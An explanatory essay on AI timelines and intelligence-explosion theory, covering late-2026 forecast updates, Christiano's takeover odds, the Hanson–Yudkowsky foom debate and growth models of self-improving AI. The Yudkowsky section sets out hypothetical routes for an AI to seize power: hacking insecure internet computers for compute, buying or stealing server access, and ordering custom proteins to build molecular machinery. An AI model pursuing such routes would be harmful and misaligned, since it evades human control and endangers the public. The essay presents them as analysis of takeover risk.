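On 5 November 2026, METR, a research group that tests AI models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of its own AI. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced that the explosion would probably happen in 2027 after all. They calculated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would, a level reached five months later in the scenario. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

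All of the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. In this update, the term means a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Lifland's median for the AI researcher had been around 2030, according to a round-up of the reactions by the AI blogger Zvi.

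Lifland and colleagues reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending the trend in the share of research tasks that Anthropic says its AI has automated gives late 2027. Staff estimates of how much more they get done with AI give mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its full model that matched the new measurement, the median fell to February 2027. It moved later again when they also required the speed-up in May to have been only 1.2.

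The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several start from information about the same company and more than one uses the measurement that prompted the update. Lifland and colleagues also wrote quickly, said there might be errors, and could not determine why their earlier model had been so wrong. Their forecast moved by three years in three months, and although the change may have been in the right direction, a shift that large makes their next forecast hard to trust.

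The claim to be five months ahead of the scenario should also be treated with caution. The group's August grade of 70 to 90% covered many kinds of progress, while the November figure covers only AI's contribution to AI research. In the February grading, that contribution was further behind the scenario than any other measure. Either AI became far more useful to researchers during 2026, or estimates of its usefulness are too rough to support a comparison in months.

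Zvi thinks that the forecasters moved in the right direction and that some people are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, because small differences in the rate of acceleration lead to very different dates. Ramez Naam is much more sceptical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmarks favour neat tasks that a computer can mark, and that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show it handling much shorter real tasks than AI 2027 predicted. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete with 80% success also grew much more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 implied, so the gap was widening.

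The case for 2027 depends heavily on Anthropic, but Naam had little data from the company, which had not released comparable detail. Both sides could be right if Anthropic is ahead of the others, or if AI can greatly speed up some parts of research while people still do the long, messy projects. The next year of data from all three companies should help distinguish these possibilities.

Paul Christiano's warnings attracted as much attention, partly because he had spent years arguing that a take-off would probably be gradual. He had also led safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, though he was speaking only for himself. At one of his public lectures in Toronto, he spoke of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and "material risk even within the next six to 18 months" (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime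 soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). By takeover he meant AI systems overpowering governments and making decisions that people used to control.

According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's summary, Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes that figure and Christiano's own looser wording, "a reasonable chance" of systems much better than people at almost everything. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), a published version of the lectures, gives roughly even odds of a takeover if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

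These numbers are a large change from 2023, when Christiano gave 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040 in his interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. The two sets are not directly comparable because the earlier question was about AI that could build a Dyson sphere (a vast structure around the Sun to collect its energy), which is harder than overthrowing a government.

Christiano's main new argument is an analogy with mathematics. He says that in October 2026 AI produced more mathematical advances than were made in the previous decade, and that machine learning is a similar kind of work. He grants that machine learning is messier and its experiments need more computing, but companies are also putting far more money and attention into automating it. The analogy is weakest where experiments matter most, because an AI researcher may have to train a model to find out whether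 an idea works, while a mathematician can often check a proof without building anything.

Most people who worry about such risks expect them later. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a takeover within months as an outlier view even among AI safety researchers, who more commonly think in terms of a few years. The article also notes that this circle is small. Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra of METR, who has given similar warnings, so their views are not independent. Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, was much less confident of that date in June 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gave a 25% chance of AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2034. He added that nobody knows how fast AI would then improve itself, and that progress might stall for lack of compute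 or "go vertical".

### What expert panels expect

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, published much later dates in June 2026. The median forecast for AGI was 2050 among its panel of experts and 2047 among its superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The experts' forecasts therefore imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so their even-odds date without that assumption would be later.

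The institute's definition is also strict. The AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, and most of the panel has to agree that it exists. A superhuman AI researcher could arrive decades before a system that passes this test, if AI turned out to be much better at programming and experiments than at, say, teaching or courtroom work. So the dates of 2050 and 2027 do not directly contradict each other. The disagreement is over how quickly an AI that excels at AI research would learn everything else, and the forecasters at the AI Futures Project think it would take months or a few years.

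The panel answered in April and May, before METR's measurement, and its members may have changed their forecasts since. The institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous eighteen months and found the same. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Anyone who heard a company leader say "six months" and assumed six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

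Those results concern short-range forecasts, mostly of test scores and similar measures. Experts who underestimate next year's benchmark score might still be right that the last few abilities will take decades. Similarly, Moravec's early success in forecasting hardware did not help him predict the date of human-level AI. But the results weaken any argument for accepting the later date simply because experts gave it.

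### Whether earlier failures count against the present forecasts

People have expected superhuman machines for more than sixty years, and every predicted date that has arrived so far has been wrong. That record might suggest that AI 2027 will be wrong too. A rule of probability from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough estimate of the odds. If something has not happened in sixty yearly trials and nothing else is known about it, the rule gives it a one in 62 chance of happening in the next.

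The rule treats every year alike, so it would give the same estimate whether AI research had stalled in 1970 or AI systems were doing most of the work at the leading companies. People take the 2027 forecasts seriously because they think recent years differ from earlier ones, and an estimate that ignores this difference cannot refute those forecasts. The estimate still shows how much evidence forecasters need before moving from a chance of about 2% to one above 50%.

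Until the first superhuman machine arrives, every forecast whose date has passed must have been wrong. Even if one were to arrive in 2028, anyone who checked the record in 2027 would find only failures. The misses therefore can't show that the event will never happen, though they can show that forecasters tend to be overconfident and that certain methods, such as inferring intelligence from hardware alone, work badly.

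Long-range forecasts of human-level AI have tended to give dates that were too early, while forecasts of AI progress over the past eighteen months mostly gave dates that were too late. A third group extends hyperbolic curves fitted to population or historical milestones and doesn't model AI. Someone can get almost any answer by choosing among these groups, so the choice needs an independent reason. Recent forecasts seem more relevant to when AI will be able to do research, because they concern the systems that would have to do it. None of the groups settles how fast such AI would improve, since nobody has seen that happen.

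People repeat bold dates from famous forecasters and forget cautious ones, which makes past forecasts look more foolish than they were. The opposite bias affects Kokotajlo, whose scenario attracted notice partly because he had done well before. Cleo Nardo, in *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026), reviews his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* and finds that the technical predictions held up. These included chatbots that write notes to themselves, AI agents, and the approximate size of the largest training run of 2024. His political and cultural predictions mostly failed. Many people made forecasts in 2021, and some would have done well by luck, but several specific successes are hard to explain by luck alone. His record justifies more trust in his views on technology than in his predictions of how governments will respond to it.

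It is also too early to call several of the best-known forecasts failures. Vinge's window runs to 2030, Kurzweil's first date is 2029, and AI 2027 has a year to go. Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 will come due sooner. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the safety group Redwood Research, tries to make that forecast precise enough to check and judges it unlikely to come true.

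Whether AI is already helping to build better AI matters more than the number of missed dates. In 2000, when Good's century ended, and in 2010, the middle of Yudkowsky's window, no AI system could do a useful share of AI research. The loop that both men described had not started, so we can't infer from its absence how it would behave. By late 2026 part of it was running. People still chose the goals and much of the direction, but AI wrote code and ran experiments that led to its successors. The new forecasts therefore differ in kind from Good's, but their dates could still be wrong, since the population loop was already running when von Foerster made his forecast and it broke anyway.

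## The 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on a sudden take-off

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for several weeks on their shared blog about what would happen once an AI system could improve itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) contains their posts and the transcript of an in-person debate from 2011. "Foom" is slang for a fast and local jump in one AI system's abilities. Yudkowsky used "fast" to mean weeks or hours, and "local" to mean that the jump would happen inside a single project, which would leave everyone else far behind.

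Hanson thought that machine intelligence could make the world economy grow many times faster than it does now. He mainly doubted that one small team could outpace the rest of the world, although people often remember the debate as one between a fast and a slow take-off.

### Yudkowsky's argument for a sudden jump

Yudkowsky began with what he called optimisation, the search through a huge number of possible designs for the few that work well. Natural selection searched in this way and produced human brains, which then searched for tools and scientific theories. In both cases, whatever did the searching stayed almost the same. Natural selection did not work any better after it had produced cats, and a physicist who discovers a new law still has the same kind of brain. Yudkowsky allowed for a few exceptions, such as sexual reproduction and the scientific method, which improved the search itself.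 He thought progress sped up after each one.

An AI system could continually improve its own search. Suppose programmers ask it for a better way to store and retrieve memories. This is an ordinary programming task, except that the AI's own memory uses the old method. If it finds a better method, it can install it in itself and use the improved memory on the next task.

Yudkowsky compared the difference to two ways of owning a bond. An investor who spends the $10 of interest each year has received $30 after three years, while one who uses the interest to buy more bonds gets compound growth. The equation changes from y = f(t), in which progress depends only on time, to dy/dt = f(y), in which the speed of progress depends on how much progress has already been made. Yudkowsky used the second equation to explain why past trends might not continue. He did not think anyone could predict a real AI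 system's progress by solving such an equation.

Self-improvement can also run out quickly. A compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, can make its own code perhaps 50% faster, but only once. EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Doug Lenat, could revise its own rules of thumb, but it stalled after a few useful changes. Yudkowsky expected self-improving AI either to stall like this or to take off. He thought steady growth at a pace people could follow was very unlikely, because each improvement would have to make the next one harder by just the right amount.

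Yudkowsky took human evolution as evidence that an intelligence explosion would not stall early. The human brain is only about three times as large as that of a typical primate of our size, and the later steps towards it did not take natural selection ten times as long as the earlier ones. So better brains had not become drastically harder to find, at least up to the human level. He argued that improvement could continue above that level because human thinking has many obvious flaws that a designer could correct. Hanson replied that he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

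Yudkowsky also expected progress to come in jumps. One insight, such as calculus, can make many problems easy, and one improvement can make several others possible. The largest jump would come when the AI understood how to do AI research.

Yudkowsky argued that a sudden take-off would stay inside one project because differently built AI systems could not easily share what they had learned. Even two copies of the same program that each saw an apple for the first time would form their own concepts of it, so they would in effect think in different languages. A project that found an improvement would therefore keep most of the benefit. He argued that its AI could then email DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours, and use the proteins to build molecular machinery.

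### Spare hardware on the internet

In Yudkowsky's argument, the internet matters mainly as a source of computing power. He imagined an AI that runs on a thousand processors and improves so slowly that its planned changes would take another fifty years. It studies the code of operating systems and routers, finds weaknesses and takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet. He supposed that ten thousand times as much computing power might make the AI improve itself only ten times faster, which would still cut the fifty years to five. Each later improvement would also have a larger effect, because it would run on all the new machines.

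A hardware overhang is computing power that already exists when somebody creates a program able to make good use of it. Yudkowsky noted that the program could get this power by renting a bigger cloud just as well as by stealing it. He also suspected a less obvious overhang in the speed of ordinary chips, which run about two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times. With the right software, existing machines might think far faster than people.

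Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence*. If software is the last missing piece, there may already be enough computing power to run vast numbers of copies at high speed when somebody finds it, and the longer that takes, the more computing power there will be. If people have the software but can't yet afford to run it, AI spreads gradually as computers get cheaper. Hanson made the same point about brain emulations, computer simulations of scanned human brains. He expected a fairly smooth transition if the scanning and modelling were ready before computers were cheap enough. But if computing already cost far less than human wages, a group that made the final modelling breakthrough could become enormously rich.

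An overhang is a one-time gain, since the AI can take over the spare machines only once. That gain would start an explosion only if the AI was already close to the point where each improvement leads to more than one further improvement. Yudkowsky's internet example also assumes that a single mind could run on scattered machines.

### Hanson's reply from economic history

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which plans to use a set of tools to improve each other and to keep the results secret until it is productive enough to take over most industries. He thought any sensible investor would want strong evidence before believing such a plan, and that people should ask for just as much evidence when the tools were AI.

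Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team should build computer tools to make itself better at building computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave a famous demonstration of the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. They understood the most powerful invention of their time better than almost anyone else, yet they did not become radically more productive. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that effective tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few key insights, and that these improvements usually come from a large community of makers and users.

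Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools never improved the brains of the people using them. Because of this difference, the example can't settle whether a take-off would be sudden. It shows that a self-improving team can fall far short of an explosion when its members' brains stay the same.

Hanson based his own forecast on growth modes he had fitted to the economic record. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Each change of mode made growth 60 to 300 times faster. Another change of similar size would cut the doubling time to between a few weeks and a few months. By Christiano's test, even a doubling time of a few months could be a fast take-off if no four-year doubling came first.

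Hanson expected this growth to be shared. When farming and industry began, no single village or factory took over the world, because latecomers could copy the pioneers and trade with them. Projects also leak information, use common standards and buy parts from each other, which helps those behind catch up. Yudkowsky's best precedent is that chimpanzees lost out completely to humans. Hanson attributed this to culture, because humans could pass on discoveries through language and chimpanzees could not copy them. Competing AI companies can copy each other much more easily.

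At the 2011 debate, the two men discussed the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that whoever could run brain emulations 10% faster than anyone else would soon control the whole market. Hanson replied that being 10% better at one thing is rarely a large advantage. Yudkowsky recalled a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others, yet the less productive ones took ten years to go out of business. He conceded that Hanson was right about real markets, because they are inefficient.

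Hanson also thought Yudkowsky's mathematics left out too much. In a real economy, dozens of things speed each other up, but the total usually grows at a steady exponential rate. An explosion would require this feedback to be much stronger than everything that slows it down. He estimated that to take over the world, an unimportant program would need to become about 10²⁰ times as capable, which is more than sixty doublings. To do that in a week, its capability would have to double every two and a half hours.

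Yudkowsky said this was not quite his claim. He expected it to take some years to bring the AI to the critical point. Its capability would then grow between a hundredfold and a millionfold, or about 7 to 20 doublings, before it could build molecular machinery. He said his main argument would still hold if the jump took two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping such a project secret for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard of. So by his own account, it might be possible to stop a two-year jump, and the project's success would depend partly on secrecy.

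Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what counts as good evidence. Hanson wanted to rely on ideas that economists had tested in many familiar cases. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have predicted the arrival of human intelligence using only familiar ideas, and Hanson granted that it might not have been possible. That possibility is a good reason to take an unprecedented event seriously, but it doesn't show how to estimate the event's speed.

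### Returns on thinking

Yudkowsky later tried to state the disagreement more exactly in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). An AI system might use its intelligence to get more computing power or write better algorithms, and so become more intelligent. He asked how much further improvement each improvement would make possible, and called this the return on cognitive reinvestment.

He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Engineers use the letter k for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In Fermi's reactor, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, the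 number would have doubled every tenth of a second, and nobody would have had time to react.

Yudkowsky sketched three possible futures, depending on the value of k. If k is below 1, AI systems quickly run out of improvements they can make, and life goes on much as before. If k is just above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole world economy, a view he attributed roughly to Hanson. If k is well above 1, one system improves itself rapidly by rewriting its software and by buying or stealing access to more servers, without waiting for new chip factories. He presented the value of k for AI as an open problem but argued for the third future.

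As in the reactor, a small difference in returns can separate a fizzle from an explosion, so people who agree on most of the facts can still expect very different outcomes. Human evolution is evidence of how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains, but it does not show whether the returns to AI research would be above or below 1. Engineers search differently from natural selection, and they also have to pay for experiments and hardware.

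### Whether anything would slow the loop down

The futurist Anders Sandberg listed factors that might limit how quickly intelligence can amplify itself, including investment, slow experiments, complex software, hardware and communication delays. Loosemore (2011), writing with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, considered each factor in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* and argued that none would prevent an explosion. They assume that somebody has already built a human-level AI system able to understand its own design, and they define an explosion as a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in research ability.

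Loosemore and Goertzel expected any convincing demonstration to attract funding, because governments and companies would race to develop the AI. If the software proved too complicated to improve, they argued, the AI could still run on faster hardware. If the first system needed a supercomputer, there would be few copies at first, but the number would grow as costs fell. They thought signal delays were a remote problem because signals in the brain are so slow.

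Slow experiments are harder to dismiss as a limit on the speed of a take-off. Loosemore and Goertzel argued that laboratories complain about a shortage of good scientists, not about the slowness of nature. They thought it would be a strange coincidence if science had reached the limits of its talent and its experimental speed at the same moment, so more intelligence should produce faster ways to experiment. This is plausible for a field short of ideas but less convincing for AI research, where additional researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments.

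Although Loosemore and Goertzel support the idea of an intelligence explosion, they side with Hanson on who would start it. They think a lone inventor is unlikely to outpace larger teams, and a large team is unlikely to keep such a project secret. They would call even a century-long climb to 1,000 times the human level an explosion "of sorts".

Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) makes the opposite case. He argues that the claim is extraordinary and needs stronger evidence than its supporters have offered. One reason is that good ideas become harder to find. For example, keeping up the regular doubling in the number of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also cites bottlenecks and physical limits, and adds that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only roughly linear gains in what computers can do.

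Defenders of the hypothesis reply that chip makers kept up the doublings for decades because the number of researchers grew, and that AI could add researchers much faster. Later models use equations to compare the effect of adding researchers with the effect of problems getting harder. Yudkowsky also observed that an intelligent system would look for ways around bottlenecks, unlike a heap of uranium, which doesn't try to push out the rod that is slowing it down. But the system couldn't get around every obstacle quickly. A new chip factory, for example, still takes years to build.

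Yudkowsky thought physical limits were too far above the level of the human brain to matter. He also argued that extra computing power sometimes achieves so little because a program's gains from more hardware depend on its software. The chess program Deep Blue, for example, had to search through enormous numbers of moves, while the champion Garry Kasparov recognised patterns.

Thorstad's objections are strongest against the demanding version of the hypothesis he set out to test, in which growth keeps accelerating. They are weaker against a shorter burst, because AI could compress five years of research into six months before running into all the obstacles he describes.

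### Who was right so far

The debate is hard to score because both men mostly described how AI might develop and seldom gave dates or numbers. One reader of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective on whose predictions were better, objected that it interpreted Hanson's predictions in ways he would not have accepted. Still, some of the two men's expectations are clear enough to compare with events.

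| Expectation | Held by | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data and computing power matter more than new designs | Hanson | largely right |
| Several competing projects stay close together | Hanson | right so far |
| Brain emulations arrive before other human-level AI | Hanson | looks wrong |
| One general system, not many specialised ones | Yudkowsky | largely right |
| A small team with modest hardware can succeed | Yudkowsky | looks wrong |
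| AI projects can't easily reuse each other's learned knowledge | Yudkowsky | wrong |
| Self-improving AI either stalls or explodes | Yudkowsky | untested |

Hanson wrote in 2011 that the abilities of superintelligences would come mainly from their knowledge and computing resources, and much less from improvements in their basic design. Since then, companies have made AI more capable largely by training bigger models on more data with more chips. The gains have been fairly continuous, and several companies with very large budgets have repeatedly overtaken each other. But Hanson also had hopes for Cyc, Lenat's attempt to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand, which never led to general intelligence.

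Hanson was also wrong about where human-level AI would probably come from. Scott Alexander notes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. This makes Hanson's detailed picture less relevant, although Christiano later revived some of Hanson's arguments for gradual progress without relying on uploading.

Yudkowsky did better on generality. He expected that an AI with human-like ability in one field, such as biology research, would also be able to learn many other jobs. He compared an AI without that breadth to an economy able to make toasters but not light bulbs. Today one model can write software, discuss law and solve mathematical problems. But there are exceptions, such as AlphaFold, a specialised Google DeepMind system that made a breakthrough in predicting protein structures in 2020, long before AI could do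 much AI research. In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, an AI solves that problem in the middle of its intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky's argument that improvements would stay inside one project has held up worst. In 2008 nobody could buy learned knowledge and add it to a new AI system. Now a developer can download a trained model's weights and build on them, and companies also train models on other models' answers. Secrecy still slows the spread of ideas, but the technical barrier he described is largely gone.

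The history of AI so far resembles a scenario that Yudkowsky considered less likely, in which programmers steadily improve an AI that cannot redesign itself until it reaches average human ability. By then it uses so much hardware that a hundred times more would not set off an intelligence explosion. He said that this outcome would count against him to some degree.

The overhang he had in mind has also shrunk. Leading AI companies already buy huge numbers of advanced chips, so there would be less idle hardware for a new system to use than he imagined. Bostrom's version has held up better, because a company can run a great many copies of a model on the machines that trained it.

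Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky has yet been proved right about what happens when AI takes over AI research. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic suggests that when AI does part of the work of improving AI, research can speed up without either stalling or exploding. Yudkowsky could reasonably answer that people still direct that work, while his argument was about an AI that redesigns itself.

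In 2008 Yudkowsky also said that his theory ruled out one result, in which programmers push an AI past the level of a very intelligent human and it keeps improving smoothly, with no explosion. If AI systems do all of the research at several companies for a few years and progress stays that smooth, he was wrong. Hanson was wrong if one company's lead instead grows from a few months to many years' worth of progress while its competitors are still trying to copy it.

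## Growth models of AI that improves AI

Yudkowsky compared AI research to a chain reaction, but he had no data on whether each improvement would lead to more than one further improvement. Economists and AI researchers have since described this feedback loop with equations and estimated some of the terms from data.

### Jones's equation with AI doing the research

Most of the recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency and L for the amount of research labour. Then

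dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is. The power λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers get about 1.6 times as much done. The number β measures how much harder ideas become to find as the field advances. If β is 0.5, then by the time efficiency has risen fourfold, the same team improves it by only half as large a percentage each year.

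With a fixed number of researchers and any β above 0, percentage growth keeps falling. Jones argued that real economies had kept growing steadily because the number of researchers kept rising. AI could make that number depend on the research itself. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies, so L = C × A, and the equation becomes

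dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The power 1 + λ − β is the feedback exponent. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is above 1 and growth is hyperbolic. This requires the extra researchers that each advance makes possible to outweigh the extra difficulty of the next advance. The population equation was also hyperbolic, with an exponent of about 2.

Papers on this subject use the letter r for two different numbers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, uses it for the feedback exponent. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses it for what amounts to the ratio λ/β. Both numbers pass 1 when λ equals β, but they can differ elsewhere. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, for example, the exponent is 1.5 and the ratio is 2.

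Since A measures efficiency, the equation describes a growing number of equally able AI researchers, which Ord calls a "labour explosion". AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, so he considers the model something of a lower bound. But the model also leaves out some obstacles, because it assumes that AI can do every part of the research and that chips limit only the number of AI copies.

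### From the exponent to a date

If efficiency triples every year, its continuous growth rate is about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3. If growth starts at that rate, the number of years until the curve reaches infinity is

1 ÷ (1.1 × (exponent − 1))

This gives about nine years for an exponent of 1.1 and under two years for an exponent of 1.5.

| Feedback exponent | Each doubling compared with the last | Years to a thousandfold gain | Years to infinity |
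|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 13.5 | never |
| 1.0 | the same | 6.3 | never |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 1.76 | 1.82 |

An exponent slightly above 1 makes less difference in the first few years than the word "singularity" suggests, and the starting speed can matter more. If AI systems made research ten times faster as soon as they took it over, every time in the table would be a tenth as long. Even with an exponent of 0.8, efficiency would then rise a thousandfold in about 16 months.

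One reason to expect a fast start, according to Forethought, is that training a leading model takes far more computing than running it. A company with enough chips to train one in 2025 could probably have run hundreds of thousands of copies. But the first AI systems able to do all AI research might be thousands of times slower than a human expert, in which case ten million of them would match only a few thousand experts until efficiency improved.

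Ord is not sure that anyone who works on these models expects infinite growth. Researchers expect the equation to stop matching reality before growth becomes infinite. Chips have physical limits, algorithms for a given kind of chip have some best possible efficiency, and some abilities need training data that nobody has collected. Progress could also stall well below any of these limits. The equation can still be useful for describing part of the growth, just as an exponential curve describes many animal populations well until food or space runs out.

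Some measures of AI could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the average time an AI system works before it makes a mistake, which becomes infinite if the system stops making mistakes on a certain kind of task, although its success rate has only reached 100%. He thinks METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete has a similar weakness. An infinite score would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system could still be bad at learning new skills or coming up with original ideas.

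### Why the generation time matters

The equation treats feedback as continuous, as if every small gain in efficiency immediately helped produce the next. In practice, developers have to train and test an AI system before it can help build its successor. Ord argues that this delay, the generation time, determines whether a singularity is possible.

Suppose the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the last: 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on. These times add up to 24 months, so an endless series of generations fits into two years. Even if each generation adds a fixed amount of capability, the total passes every finite level before the two years are over.

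Suppose the generation time falls from 12 months to 6 and then to 3, but stays at 3 after that. Only four generations fit into the first two years, and 16 into the first five. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is finite at every date, however large the gains are. If every generation doubles efficiency, growth becomes exponential once the generation time stops falling, at 16-fold a year. If each generation multiplies efficiency by more than the last one did, growth stays faster than exponential.

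Ord proves that when capability grows in steps, it reaches infinity at a finite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit, so even enormous gains can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

Continuous equations also allow growth that is faster than exponential without a singularity, but only in a narrow range of cases. One example is dA/dt = A × log A, where the percentage growth rate rises by the same amount every time A grows tenfold. The curve eventually overtakes every exponential but stays finite at every date. If dA/dt is instead proportional to a power of A, even an exponent of 1.01 produces a singularity. Once there is a minimum generation time, however, growth that is faster than exponential but always finite becomes the normal result of strong feedback. If an AI measure grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30%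 the month after, progress would clearly be accelerating, but not necessarily towards a singularity.

The minimum time depends on the slowest step that AI developers can't skip. In Ord's examples, designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, improving pretraining (the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge amount of data) takes months, and changing the software around a model takes seconds. The short loops change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements if the rest stays the same.

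Eth and Davidson argue that training could become much quicker. If algorithms became 30 times more efficient, a company could use a factor of three to shorten the training run and the remaining factor of ten to train a larger model. Companies would also have a strong reason to shorten training if progress were so fast that models soon became outdated. They therefore think the need to train new models would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

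Ord agrees that generation times could fall a long way, but he doubts that they could get arbitrarily close to zero. If every generation doubles efficiency, a minimum generation time of three months allows a 16-fold gain each year, while a minimum of one month allows a gain of about 4,000-fold. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, since outsiders can't tell from test scores alone how long each generation takes.

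### What past research suggests about the exponent

As AI improves, more AI researchers can work on improving it, but new ideas also get harder to find. Forethought illustrates this with an example in which AI systems write research papers. One system writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four systems need four and a half months. Progress is slowing down in this case, since each doubling takes longer than the last.

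If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the time per doubling shrinks from two months to one and a half, then to just over one, and the endless series of doublings takes eight months in total. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows less than twofold, because the number of systems doubles each time.

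Eth and Davidson tried to estimate the actual ratio from the history of computer science by comparing how fast software had improved with how fast the total amount of research had grown. If software efficiency doubled twice while the total research done doubled once, the ratio would be 2. Researchers can use this method to estimate the ratio before AI takes over the research, assuming that AI researchers would face the same rise in difficulty as human ones.

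The most relevant evidence came from image recognition. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, measured research effort by the number of researchers in the field. Its central estimate of the ratio was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best use of limited resources), 1.6 for the data efficiency of game-playing AI, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. Epoch's preliminary work suggested that the ratio for language models was at least as high as for image recognition.

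With a ratio of 1.4, the feedback exponent still depends on λ, which is lower the more researchers get in each other's way. If λ is 1, the exponent is about 1.3, and growth that starts at threefold a year reaches infinity in about three years. If λ is 0.5, the exponent is about 1.14, and reaching infinity takes more than six years. The lower end of Epoch's range implies no singularity for any λ.

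Eth and Davidson's best guess for the ratio was between 1 and 4 before they allowed for fixed hardware, and between 0.5 and 2 afterwards. They lowered it because researchers' computing power grew throughout the period in the data, which let them run more experiments. This growth may also have kept making new ideas easy to find, as people tried algorithms at sizes that earlier hardware couldn't handle. Neither would happen with a fixed stock of chips.

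The adjusted range extends well below and well above 1, so the evidence doesn't show whether software alone could start an explosion. Eth and Davidson thought such an explosion was "at least decently likely" if nobody intervened. They also warned that progress could be very fast for a while even if the ratio were below 1. If the first doubling took one month and the ratio were 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but software would still improve about 30-fold in the first ten months.

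### Whether more researchers can make up for a lack of compute

Additional AI researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments, unless they chose and designed those experiments well enough to need fewer.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, extra labour can make up for fixed compute without limit, but if it is below 1, fixed compute limits research effort however many researchers there are. With an elasticity of 0.5, for instance, if labour and compute start out equally important, an infinite number of researchers would only double research effort.

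Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out that if the elasticity is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that λ is larger than β. If it is below 1, an explosion on fixed compute requires ideas to become easier to find as the field advances. They considered this implausible, because human researchers could then produce an explosion without help from AI.

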